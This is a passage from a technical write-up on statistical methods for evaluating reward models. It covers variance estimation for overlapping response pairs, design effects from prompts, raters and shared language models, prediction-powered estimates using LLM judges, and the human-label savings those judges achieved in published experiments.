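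Huang also used real results from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which 134 AI systems had attempted the same 500 tasks. Of the 8,911 pairs of systems, 15.9% had scores within 5 points of each other. Four methods that account for pairs sharing a system gave intervals 2.35 to 2.86 times as wide as the naive one. Those intervals apply to a hypothetical population of future systems. For the 134 systems on the leaderboard, the 15.9% figure covers every pair, so it has no sampling error from the choice of systems. Because the leaderboard isn't a random sample, this comparison can't show which of the wider intervals has the right coverage.

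### Two repairs for shared responses

The dyadic sandwich, one of Huang's four methods, estimates the variance by adding up the products of residuals from pairs that share a response. A dyad is a pair of units, such as two countries or two responses. For $n$ responses and $P = n(n-1)/2$ pairs, let $r_{ij} = h(i,j) - U$ be the residual of a pair, and let $d_i = \sum_{j \ne i} r_{ij}$ be the sum of the residuals that involve response $i$. The variance estimate is

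$$\hat V = \frac{1}{P^2}\Big(\sum_{i} d_i^2 - \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}^2\Big).$$

Squaring $d_i$ produces every product of two pairs that share response $i$. Summing these squares over all responses counts each pair's own square twice, once for each of its responses, so the formula subtracts one copy.

Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, prove that this kind of estimate converges to the right value as the number of independent units grows. They derive it for regression, but it also applies to an agreement rate, which is a regression with only a constant. In their simulations it became reliable at around 50 to 100 units, regardless of the number of pairs.

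The delete-one-item jackknife from the previous section also works here. It can differ from the sandwich in small samples, as the five hand-rated responses show. Four of the responses have $d_i = -0.2$ and the fifth has $0.8$, so the sandwich gives $(0.80 - 1.60)/100 = -0.008$, which is impossible for a variance. For the jackknife, the estimate is 5/6 after removing A, B, D or E and 4/6 after removing C, which gives a standard error of 0.133. The jackknife variance can't be negative, but it tends to be too large. *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) attributes this to an inequality Efron and Stein proved in 1981, which says that the jackknife overestimates the variance on average. In Huang's data, the jackknife interval was 9% wider than the sandwich interval.

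If people make direct choices and a judge predicts the rest, the evaluator can put each pair's corrected value,

$$\hat A_{ij} + \frac{\xi_{ij}}{\pi_{ij}}\big(A_{ij} - \hat A_{ij}\big),$$

in place of $h(i,j)$ in the sandwich. Chiang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Dyadic Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Analyzing Determinants of Free Trade Agreements*, prove a limit theorem for a broad class of estimators on dyadic data. The AIPW estimate fits their conditions if the labeling probabilities don't shrink toward zero as the pool grows.

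### Five hundred prompts with four responses each

A typical reward-model test has 500 prompts with four responses each. Four responses form six pairs, so there are 3,000 pairs in total. If the agreement rate is 72% and people label every pair, treating the pairs as independent gives a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{3{,}000}} = 0.008.$$

But results from the same prompt tend to move together. Let $\rho$ now be the average correlation between the results of two pairs from one prompt, and $m$ the number of pairs per prompt. The variance is larger than the naive one by a factor known in survey sampling as the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, attributes to the statistician Leslie Kish:

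$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With six pairs per group and a correlation of 0.3 within groups, the variance is $1 + 5 \times 0.3 = 2.5$ times as large as it would be for independent pairs, so the 3,000 pairs give the same precision as 1,200 independent ones. The standard error is $0.008 \times \sqrt{2.5} = 0.013$, and the 95% interval is ±2.5 points instead of ±1.6. The ±1.6 interval, which ignores the correlation, would contain the true rate only about 78% of the time.

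Part of this correlation comes from shared responses and part from the prompt. Each of the six pairs shares a response with four of the others but not with the fifth. Suppose the correlation is 0.325 for pairs that share a response and 0.2 for pairs that don't, which averages to 0.3. A dyadic sandwich estimator that allows only for shared responses would then give a design effect of 2.3, slightly below the full value of 2.5.

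The gap grows quickly with the number of responses. In the DualEval coding pool, 18 responses per prompt form 153 pairs. Each pair shares a response with 32 other pairs and only the prompt with the remaining 120. With the same correlations, allowing for shared responses alone gives a design effect of 11.4, and allowing for the shared prompt as well gives 35.4. Even if people labeled all 45,900 pairs, the interval for new prompts would be ±2.4 points, compared with ±0.4 under the formula that assumes independent pairs.

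The design effect also helps the evaluator plan the sample size. To reach ±2 points with six pairs per prompt, the evaluator needs about 4,840 choices on 807 prompts. With one pair per prompt, about 1,940 choices are enough, but they require 1,940 prompts. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) gives sample-size formulas of this kind for accuracy and related measures, with the correlation estimated from a pilot.

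### One corrected value per prompt

The evaluator doesn't need to estimate $\rho$ to get a valid interval. If the prompts are independent draws, it is enough to calculate one corrected value for each prompt and see how much those values vary. For prompt $g$ with $m_g$ pairs,

$$D_g = \frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{p \in g}\Big[\hat A_p + \frac{\xi_p}{\pi_p}\big(A_p - \hat A_p\big)\Big].$$

With $G$ prompts, the estimate and its squared standard error are

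$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g} D_g, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 = \frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{g}\big(D_g - \hat\theta\big)^2.$$

Suppose the judge predicts agreement on five of a prompt's six pairs, and the evaluator buys a human label for one pair, chosen with probability 1/6. If the human confirms the judge's prediction, $D_g = 5/6$. If the human disagrees with the reward model on a pair where the judge predicted agreement, the correction is $-1$, so $D_g = 5/6 - 1 = -1/6$. A single $D_g$ can fall below 0 or above 1 because only the average has to be a sensible agreement rate.

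This works because the $D_g$ are now the independent units. Shared responses, a hard prompt and a judge that repeats a mistake all affect the size of a single $D_g$, so the spread across prompts reflects their combined effect. Unlabeled prompts are included too, since each has a $D_g$ based on predictions.

Frauen and colleagues prove a limit theorem with this structure for their rankings of language models. Each prompt contributes a prediction plus weighted corrections from its labeled pairs, and the variance comes from the spread across prompts. An agreement rate is a special case if every prompt has the same number of responses and the label records whether the human agreed with the reward model. In their simulations of average win rates, which have the same form, the 95% intervals covered the true values in 94% to 97% of runs with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts. Without the corrections, coverage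 was 15% to 20%.

The formula for $\hat\theta$ weights prompts equally. If the target weights pairs equally and prompts have different numbers of responses, the estimate is a ratio. With $T_g = m_g D_g$ as the total for prompt $g$,

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_g T_g}{\sum_g m_g}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{SE}}^2 = \frac{\sum_g \big(T_g - m_g\hat\theta\big)^2}{\big(\sum_g m_g\big)^2}.$$

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove a limit theorem for this pair-weighted case with a tuned weight $\lambda$ on the predictions. Their clusters can be fully labeled, partly labeled or unlabeled. They tune $\lambda$ by comparing totals across clusters, because a judge that predicts individual pairs well may still predict differences between prompts badly.

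The researchers tested the method on 67,062 frames from 2,266 Japanese news broadcasts, estimating how often the prime minister was on screen. People had labeled every frame, and a face-recognition system supplied the predictions. Frames from the same broadcast are highly correlated (0.71). Ordinary prediction-powered intervals, which treat frames as independent, contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of repetitions. The cluster-based intervals contained it in 93% to 95%, except when the researchers labeled whole broadcasts and chose only 5% of them (about 113), where coverage fell to 88%.

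The evaluator has to keep the same groups intact when estimating anything from the labels. In cross-fitting, all pairs from a prompt belong in the same fold. Otherwise, the predictor is trained on labels that share a prompt with the ones it is meant to predict. A jackknife should remove all of a prompt's pairs together.

### Labeling a prompt's responses together

If the evaluator draws single responses independently at 20%, only 4% of a prompt's pairs get both ratings, so each usable pair has a weight of $1/0.2^2 = 25$. The evaluator can instead make one draw per prompt and have people rate all four responses or none. With $\xi_g$ now recording that single decision, the prompt's value becomes

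$$D_g = \frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{p \in g}\hat h_p + \frac{\xi_g}{\pi_g}\cdot\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{p \in g}\big(h_p - \hat h_p\big),$$

where $h_p$ is the true kernel for pair $p$ and $\hat h_p$ the predicted one. The product of two weights has turned into a single weight of 5.

The drawback is that the labels come from fewer prompts. The table compares several ways to allocate 400 labels within the 500-prompt pool. We assume that the judge wrongly predicts agreement or disagreement on 15% of pairs, and that its errors average zero and have a correlation of 0.3 within a prompt.

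| What people label | How the evaluator draws | Usable pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single responses | Each response separately | 120 | ±7.9 points |
| Single responses | All four responses to a prompt | 600 | ±5.1 points |
| Direct choices | All six pairs of a prompt | 400 | ±6.1 points |
| Direct choices | Each pair separately | 400 | ±4.4 points |

Ratings should therefore cover whole prompts, because scattered ratings waste most of the budget. Direct choices should instead be spread across prompts, because a choice on a new prompt adds more information than another choice on the same one. Similarly, Broska and Howes found that concentrating labels in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the typical error when 5% of frames were labeled, but added at most 7% when at least half were. Whole prompts can still be better value if raters who have read a prompt and its first two responses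 charge much less for the rest.

The judge adds very little in the last row, since human choices on 400 different prompts would also give about ±4.4 points without it. Judge labels can't reduce the error that comes from having only 500 prompts, and spreading 400 choices over them already covers most of them. Broska and Howes saw only small gains from predictions when they spread the labels, for the same reason. A larger supply of prompts would help. With 5,000 prompts and the same 400 choices, the interval would shrink to ±3.9 points.

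Active labeling still works with whole prompts. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the section on labeling probabilities applies with prompts in place of pairs, so the best $\pi_g$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{E}\big[\bar e_g^{\,2} \mid x_g\big]}{c_g}},$$

where $\bar e_g$ is the judge's average error over the prompt's pairs, $x_g$ is what the evaluator knows about the prompt and $c_g$ is the price of labeling it. A prompt on which the judge makes two opposite mistakes needs no extra attention, because they cancel in the average. Broska and Howes's theorem doesn't cover this, since it requires labeling probabilities that don't depend on the data. Frauen and colleagues' theorem allows them to depend on the prompt.

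### Raters who judge many prompts

The per-prompt method assumes that different prompts are independent. This assumption fails if the same people judge many of them. A rater who likes short answers will disagree on many prompts with a reward model that scores long ones higher.

Suppose ten raters share the work, and their long-run agreement rates with the reward model have a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of ten such rates differs from the average for all possible raters by typically

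$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{10}} = 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

Collecting more pairs from the same ten raters doesn't reduce this error, and neither does adding judge labels, because the corrections still depend on those raters. In the fully labeled 500-prompt example, including this error raises the standard error from 1.3 to $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 2.0$ points and widens the interval from ±2.5 to ±4.0. With unlimited prompts and the same ten raters, the interval would still be ±3.1. Dividing the original work among 50 raters would narrow it to ±2.9.

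The evaluator can check for this by comparing the raters' agreement rates. With 300 randomly assigned pairs each, chance alone would give the rates a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, so a true standard deviation of 5 points would appear as about 5.6. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) gives individual preferences as a reason to expect a group of people to be less consistent than a single language model. Its measure of unexplained variation was 1.25 for people, 0.32 for GPT-4o and 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B. Since Llama is a single model and scored almost as high as people, different tastes can't be the only source of inconsistency.

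When each rater judges every prompt, *Two-way Clustering Robust Variance Estimator in Quantile Regression Models* (2026) gives a decomposition that separates these sources. With $G$ prompts and $H$ raters, the variance of an average is

$$\frac{V_{\text{prompt}}}{G} + \frac{V_{\text{rater}}}{H} + \frac{V_{\text{rest}}}{GH}.$$

Only a larger $H$ shrinks the middle term. Two-way clustering, the usual way to estimate the total variance, adds the variance from grouping by prompt to that from grouping by rater, then subtracts what the two have in common.

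For a corrected estimate, the unlabeled pairs have no rater, so the formula needs a small change. Let $e_p = \frac{\xi_p}{\pi_p}(A_p - \hat A_p - \hat\delta)$ be the weighted error of pair $p$ after subtracting the average correction $\hat\delta$, and let $f_p$ be $e_p$ plus the pair's prediction minus the average prediction. Then, for $P$ pairs,

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{P^2}\Bigg[\sum_g\Big(\sum_{p \in g} f_p\Big)^2 + \sum_k\Big(\sum_{p \in k} e_p\Big)^2 - \sum_{g,k}\Big(\sum_{p \in g,\,k} e_p\Big)^2\Bigg],$$

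where $k$ runs over raters and the last sum covers the pairs from prompt $g$ that rater $k$ judged. Predictions appear only in the prompt term because raters don't affect them.

Chiang, Kato and colleagues (2019), in *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, prove a general limit theorem for two-way data that can apply to an AIPW estimate. The theorem requires both the number of prompts and the number of raters to grow. If the evaluator trains a predictor on the labels, it also requires a stricter form of cross-fitting, in which the predictor used for a given label is trained without any labels from the same group of prompts or the same group of raters.

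*Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) adds the variance clustered by prompt to the variance clustered by rater without subtracting their overlap. This keeps the estimate from going negative, which can happen with the usual formula. Leaving out the subtraction makes no difference in large samples if every rater judges every prompt. In a reward-model test, where a prompt may get only one label, it counts most of the labeling variance twice and can make the standard error up to about 40% too large.

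Two-way clustering is safe to use when one of the groupings turns out not to matter. *Asymptotic Theory for Two-Way Clustering* (2023) shows that the estimate then converges to the ordinary one-way variance, even with groups of different sizes. When neither prompts nor raters have much effect alone but particular combinations do, the errors may not be normally distributed. *Bootstrap Inference under General Two-way Clustering* (2026) divides two-way data into five cases and proves that in one of them no method gives uniformly valid intervals without further assumptions.

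Having too few raters is the more common problem. GYROval cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to have a 5% false-positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. Broska and Howes got only 88% coverage with about 113 labeled broadcasts, which shows that even 50 groups may not be enough when groups differ greatly in size. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors also fail in small evaluations and suggest a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate.

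An evaluator with ten raters can more simply report agreement with those ten people. *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality* (2024) shows that clustering in two directions is justified only if, in each direction, either the sampling or the assignment of the data is clustered. The ten raters are then the whole population of interest rather than a sample, so the 1.6 points disappear if the work is assigned at random. The report should say that the result covers only those raters.

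### Near-duplicate prompts and shared language models

Prompts can also come in groups, such as five rewordings of each question or the same question in several languages. If the 500 prompts are really 100 questions in five versions, and the results for two versions of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the grouping adds another design effect of $1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. The standard error in the main example rises from 1.3 to 2.2 points.

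When several prompts reword the same question, the fix is to calculate one value per question instead of one per prompt. *Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how language models respond to people who disclose mental health problems, does this with reworded questionnaire items. It averages the results within 42 symptom groups and calculates standard errors from the 42 averages. The spread of these averages reflects whatever correlation the data has within each group. The paper calls the method conservative on the grounds that it assumes a correlation of 1, but it makes no such assumption. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors as a "sliding scale" between groups that act as one observation and groups whose members are unrelated. The 42-group method is conservative only if those symptoms are the whole population of interest, because differences between them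 would then not be sampling error.

Unnecessary grouping widens the interval only a little, provided there are still plenty of groups. On SWE-bench, Huang's interval for new tasks was 2.1 points wide when he resampled tasks one at a time and 2.4 when he resampled the 12 software repositories they came from. Twelve repositories are too few to make the wider interval very reliable. The evaluator should define the groups before seeing the labels, for example by source or by similarity of wording.

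Responses written by the same language model form a group that cuts across prompts. If a reward model overrates one language model's style, it can misorder that model's responses on every prompt. This adds no error to an estimate of agreement on responses from the 18 language models in DualEval, because those models are fixed. But if the estimate should apply to future language models, the 18 are a sample, and each pair of responses is also a pair of sampled models. Suppose the average agreement on comparisons that involve a given model has a standard deviation of 4 points across models. By the first-order variance formula, this adds a standard error of about $2 \times 4/\sqrt{18} = 1.9$ points, which more prompts can't remove.

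Two-way clustering by "first model" and "second model" doesn't solve this, because a language model can be first in one pair and second in another, and the formula would treat those pairs as unrelated. Chiang, Ma and colleagues stress that dyadic data needs its own theory for this reason. An evaluator would have to combine clustering by prompt with a dyadic formula for models. Models from one developer may also resemble each other, which would further reduce the number of independent units. Huang judged the available records too poor to group the SWE-bench systems by family. Of the 134 systems, 43 had no model label, and a separate grouping by submission site or organization put 29 systems in one group.

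### Choosing an interval

The table gives an interval for a corrected estimate under each data structure. "None known" means the interval has a reasonable derivation but no published proof for AIPW estimates.

| Data | Interval | Proof for AIPW estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that share nothing | Spread of the pairs' corrected values | Zrnic and Candès |
| Fixed pool, direct choices drawn independently | Labeling variance only; ignore overlap | Standard sampling theory |
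| Fixed pool, separately rated responses | Labeling variance by response, or a simulation | None known; Bhattacharya and colleagues cover the case without predictions |
| Independent responses to one prompt, rated | Item formula with centered residuals, or jackknife | Wang and colleagues, for the unnormalized estimator |
| Independent responses to one prompt, direct choices on overlapping pairs | Dyadic sandwich | General theorem of Chiang, Ma and colleagues |
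| Many independent prompts | Spread of one corrected value per prompt | Frauen and colleagues; Broska and Howes for tuned predictions |
| Near-duplicate prompts | Spread of one corrected value per group | The same theorems, with groups as the units |
| Many prompts and many raters | Two-way clustering | General theorem of Chiang, Kato and colleagues |
| Many prompts and about ten raters | Prompt clustering, with the claim limited to those raters | None known for a wider population of raters |
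| Many prompts, with future language models as the target | Clustering by prompt combined with a dyadic formula for models | None known |

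## How many labels the method has saved in experiments

In four tests on real data, Wang and colleagues needed roughly 20% to 60% fewer labels with active labeling than with human labels alone. None of these tests involved a reward model. Evidence from human preference data suggests smaller savings, and one experiment shows none.

### Effective sample size

Wang and colleagues compare three estimates at each labeling budget. The classical estimate uses only human labels from a uniform random sample. The uniform estimate adds predicted labels but gives every item the same probability of being labeled by a human. The active estimate also adds predicted labels, but lets that probability vary between items.

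The effective sample size of an estimate, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of labels the classical estimate would need to have the same variance. If 400 labels have an effective sample size of 500, there are two ways to express the gain:

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n_b} - 1 = 25\% \text{ more effective labels}, \qquad 1 - \frac{n_b}{n_{\text{eff}}} = 20\% \text{ fewer labels}.$$

The second percentage matters for a budget, and it is always the smaller one when there is a gain. The table uses it throughout.

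| Test | Budgets | Fewer labels, active | Fewer labels, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income inequality | 800–16,000 | about 60% | not stated |
| Hemoglobin change around anesthesia | 76–304 | about 20% | about 11% |
| Political leaning of news articles | 19–380 | about 20% | about 11% |
| Skew of bike rentals | 1,892–3,275 | 32–33% | 27–29% |
| Hemoglobin, with a poor predictor | 76–304 | 11–16% | 7–12% more labels |

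The two 11% figures follow from the statement that active labeling needed about 10% fewer labels than uniform labeling. The 60% and 20% figures may be slightly too high. Wang and colleagues describe them as fewer labels, but their appendix tables use "sample savings" to mean the extra labels the baseline needs, as a percentage of the labels active labeling uses. If the main text does the same, 60% becomes 38% and 20% becomes 17%.

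The income test used US census data to estimate the Gini index, defined here as the average difference between two people's incomes. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, predicted each person's income from facts such as age, education and occupation.

The hemoglobin test used records from a database of 6,388 operations. For each patient whose hemoglobin was measured both before and after anesthesia began, the researchers subtracted the first level after from the last level before. They then estimated the probability that the sum of two random patients' differences is positive, which the Wilcoxon signed-rank test is based on. The kernel for this probability is 0 or 1, like the agreement kernel.

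The bike-rental test estimated the third central moment of the logarithm of rental counts, a measure of skew that compares three records at a time. With 1,892 labels, the effective sample size was 2,843 for the active estimate and 2,683 for the uniform one. Most of the gain came from the predictions, and choosing which records to label increased the effective sample size by only 6%.

The last test used a deliberately poor predictor, a linear model in place of XGBoost. The uniform estimate's effective sample size was 6% to 11% below the number of labels, but the active estimate's was 11% to 19% above it. The labeling rule could still find the cases where the linear model was likely to be wrong.

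### The cost of the pilot

These savings don't count the labels used to train the predictor and the labeling rule. The bike-rental test used 1,000 labels for this training. Adding them to the smallest budget gives 2,892 human labels, which by themselves would have given a slightly more precise estimate than the active method's 2,843 effective labels. At the largest budget, the active method saves 520 labels even with the training labels included.

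The income test also used 1,000 training labels. If the 60% figure is right, a budget of 800 labels gives the precision of 2,000, so the net saving is only 200 labels once the training labels are counted. At a budget of 16,000, the training labels hardly matter. The hemoglobin test used 760 training labels, ten times the 76 or so it saved at the largest budget, so it had no net saving at any budget. Using old labels or a ready-made judge can avoid much of this extra labeling.

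### The test closest to a reward model

The political test estimated Kendall's tau between GPT-3.5's labels of news articles and human labels. Here GPT-3.5 stands in for the reward model, and its labels for the reward scores. Tau was about 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to an agreement rate of 65% to 70% if ties count as half an agreement. Real reward models agree with human raters at similar rates.

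GPT-3.5 also supplied the predicted human labels, so the predictions carried information only about ties. With $S_i$ as GPT-3.5's label for article $i$, the predicted kernel is

$$\hat h(i,j) = \operatorname{sign}\big[(S_i - S_j)^2\big],$$

which is 0 if GPT-3.5 gave both articles the same label and 1 otherwise. The plug-in average is therefore the share of pairs in the pool that GPT-3.5 did not tie. Call this share $u$, and let $\hat u$ be the same share among the human-labeled articles. With equal labeling probabilities, the normalized estimator simplifies to

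$$\hat\tau_{\text{labeled}} + (u - \hat u),$$

where $\hat\tau_{\text{labeled}}$ is tau computed from the human-labeled articles alone. The predictions only correct for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few ties.

Suppose GPT-3.5 leaves 60% of the pool's pairs untied but only 55% of the labeled pairs. The formula then adds 0.05 to tau. If the true tau is 0.35, the average kernel among untied pairs is $0.35/0.60 = 0.58$, so a better adjustment would be $0.58 \times 0.05$, or about 0.03. The formula adds too much because it treats every untied pair as an agreement.

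How much this helps depends on how often GPT-3.5 uses each label. If it used all three equally often, every article would tie with a third of the others. The share $\hat u$ would barely change from sample to sample, and the correction would be close to zero. If it labeled 70% of articles left, 15% center and 15% right, a left article would tie with 70% of the others, and a center or right article with 15%. Samples would differ much more in their share of ties, so there would be more to correct.

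If the reward scores had no ties, $u$ and $\hat u$ would both be 1, and the 11% saving from the predictions would disappear. Rounding the scores to create ties wouldn't restore the saving, because rounding would change the quantity being estimated.

The further 10% came from the labeling rule, which used predictions from a second model, GPT-4. Some of that could carry over to a reward model, but the rule would have to change. With a constant predicted kernel, the original rule favors items with low expected agreement, but the normalized estimator needs more labels for items whose agreement is likely to be far above or below average.

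An evaluator could avoid both problems by using the separate judge's predictions in the plug-in average as well. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4's labels for these articles but didn't report a test of this design, so we don't know how many labels it would have saved in the experiment most like a reward-model evaluation.

### What the coverage results test

Wang and colleagues ran 3,000 trials, redrawing only the choice of which items to label each time, and treated the estimate from the fully labeled dataset as the true value. The 90% intervals contained that value in close to 90% of trials.

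These trials test the labeling and the correction, but not the assumption that the items are i.i.d. If half the news articles were lightly edited copies of the other half, the pool would provide much less information about news articles in general. The trials would not reveal this, because every trial uses the same articles and the labeling decisions are independent by design. For the same reason, such trials on reward-model data would not detect dependence between responses to the same prompt.

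Reusing the same pool each time affects the savings less. Drawing a new pool each time would add the same amount to the variance of the classical and active estimates, so two estimates that are equally precise on fixed data would still be equally precise. But if that added variance is large, as it is when there are few prompts, changing the number of labels has little effect on the width of the interval.

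### Results on human preferences

The Arena experiment of Chen and colleagues estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three rivals, with human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The accuracy they report for each judge makes it possible to calculate the saving to expect. From the variance formula for a tuned weight, the fraction of labels saved is

$$\rho^2\Big(1 - \frac{n_b}{N}\Big), \qquad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)},$$

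where $\theta$ is now the true win rate, $p$ is the judge-only win rate, and $J$ is the sum of the judge's two accuracy rates minus 1.

| Rival model | Judge | $J$ | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 0.31 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o-mini | 0.14 | 2% |
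| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 2% |

Each $J$ comes from only 41 to 49 votes and has a standard error of roughly 0.13, so much of the variation between rows could be chance. Larger datasets give more precise estimates. Xu and Sun found that GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of human choices in another Arena dataset. If the judge is equally accurate whichever response the human chose, and the votes split evenly, this implies a saving of at most 13%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that a much smaller judge, Llama-3-8B, matched 62.9% of Arena choices, which implies a saving of at most 7% under the same assumptions.

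The tuned intervals were somewhat wider than those the standard formula gives for the human labels alone, so the intervals themselves show no saving. Estimating the weight from about 45 labels should add only around 2% to the variance, which doesn't explain the extra width. Chen and colleagues compared the tuned method with other ways of using the judge but did not report an interval from human labels alone.

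Frauen and colleagues tested their ranking method, DMLRank, on real data, but their results don't measure a saving either. They used all the available human labels, with no smaller budget for comparison, and used no predictions from a language-model judge. They applied the method once to 32,980 Arena comparisons of 20 language models and once to 2,396 comparisons of six models on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The rankings were largely consistent with an earlier published ranking. Without the correction based on human labels, the confidence intervals shrank to almost nothing and were probably invalid.

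Gao and colleagues report label savings on Arena votes compared with another method that uses predictions, not with using human labels alone.

### Why the savings differ

The number of labels saved depends mostly on how accurate the predictions are. Zrnic and Candès's original experiments on active inference covered opinion surveys, census data and proteins, and in one of them they reported saving more than 80% of the labels. Savings this large are possible because, under their variance formula, a small labeled sample gives almost the same precision as labeling the whole pool when the predictions are nearly perfect.

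Raters disagree, which makes human preferences harder to predict and limits the accuracy of even a perfect judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore argues that evaluators have to keep collecting human labels.

Choosing what to label helps only when the prediction errors vary predictably. Compared with uniform labeling, it reduced the number of labels by about 6% in the bike-rental test and 10% in the hemoglobin and political tests. The reduction was 20% to 22% with the poor hemoglobin predictor because choosing what to label partly made up for the bad predictions, but the total saving was still smaller than with the good predictor.

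The savings also depend on the kernel. In the Gini index, one very high income produces a large difference in every pair it enters. If a model can tell who is likely to have a high income, the labeling rule can concentrate on the few people who affect the estimate most. The third moment also gives extreme values a large influence. In an agreement rate, each pair counts as 0 or 1, so a response that the reward model badly misjudges has a limited effect. The hemoglobin and political tests also have bounded kernels, so they are better guides to a reward-model evaluation than the 60% from the income test.

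### A planning range

The next table starts from the accuracies of judges on Arena votes. It assumes that the prompts are independent, the reward model agrees with human raters on 72% of pairs, and humans label 5% of the pool, with every pair equally likely to be labeled. In the last column, the judge is also wrong on half of the pairs that the reward model gets wrong, which is more overlap than chance would produce.

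| Judge's agreement with humans | Fewer labels, unrelated mistakes | Fewer labels, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 5% | 3% |
| 68% | 10% | 6% |
| 75% | 20% | 12% |
| 80% | 30% | 21% |

At the measured judge accuracies of 63% and 68%, predictions would likely save 3% to 10% of human labels. Choosing pairs well might save up to another 10% of what remains, if the evaluator can reliably predict the judge's errors. A cautious plan would therefore assume a saving of 0% to 20% compared with human labels alone, with 10% as a reasonable middle value. Savings near 30% are possible if the judge matches humans on 75% of pairs, its mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, and the evaluator uses a good labeling rule. An evaluator shouldn't cut the labeling budget in advance on that basis.

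A 10% saving in human labels may be worth less than the judge labels cost. Estimating the DualEval coding rate to within 2 points takes about 1,850 human labels, so the method saves 185 labels, or 185 dollars at one dollar each. If the human labels cover 5% of the pool, the judge has to label about 37,000 items, which could cost up to 370 dollars at a cent each. At ten dollars per human label, the same 10% saves 1,850 dollars, well above the cost of the judge labels.

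The first batch of human labels can narrow this range for a particular reward model and judge. Suppose the first 200 labels, drawn uniformly, show a correlation of 0.33 between predicted and true agreement, about what the 68% judge would give if its mistakes were unrelated to the reward model's. The 95% interval for that correlation is roughly 0.20 to 0.45, which means saving between 4% and 19% of the labels. The evaluator can use the lower end of that interval to decide how many more labels to collect, and keep the first 200 in the final estimate.
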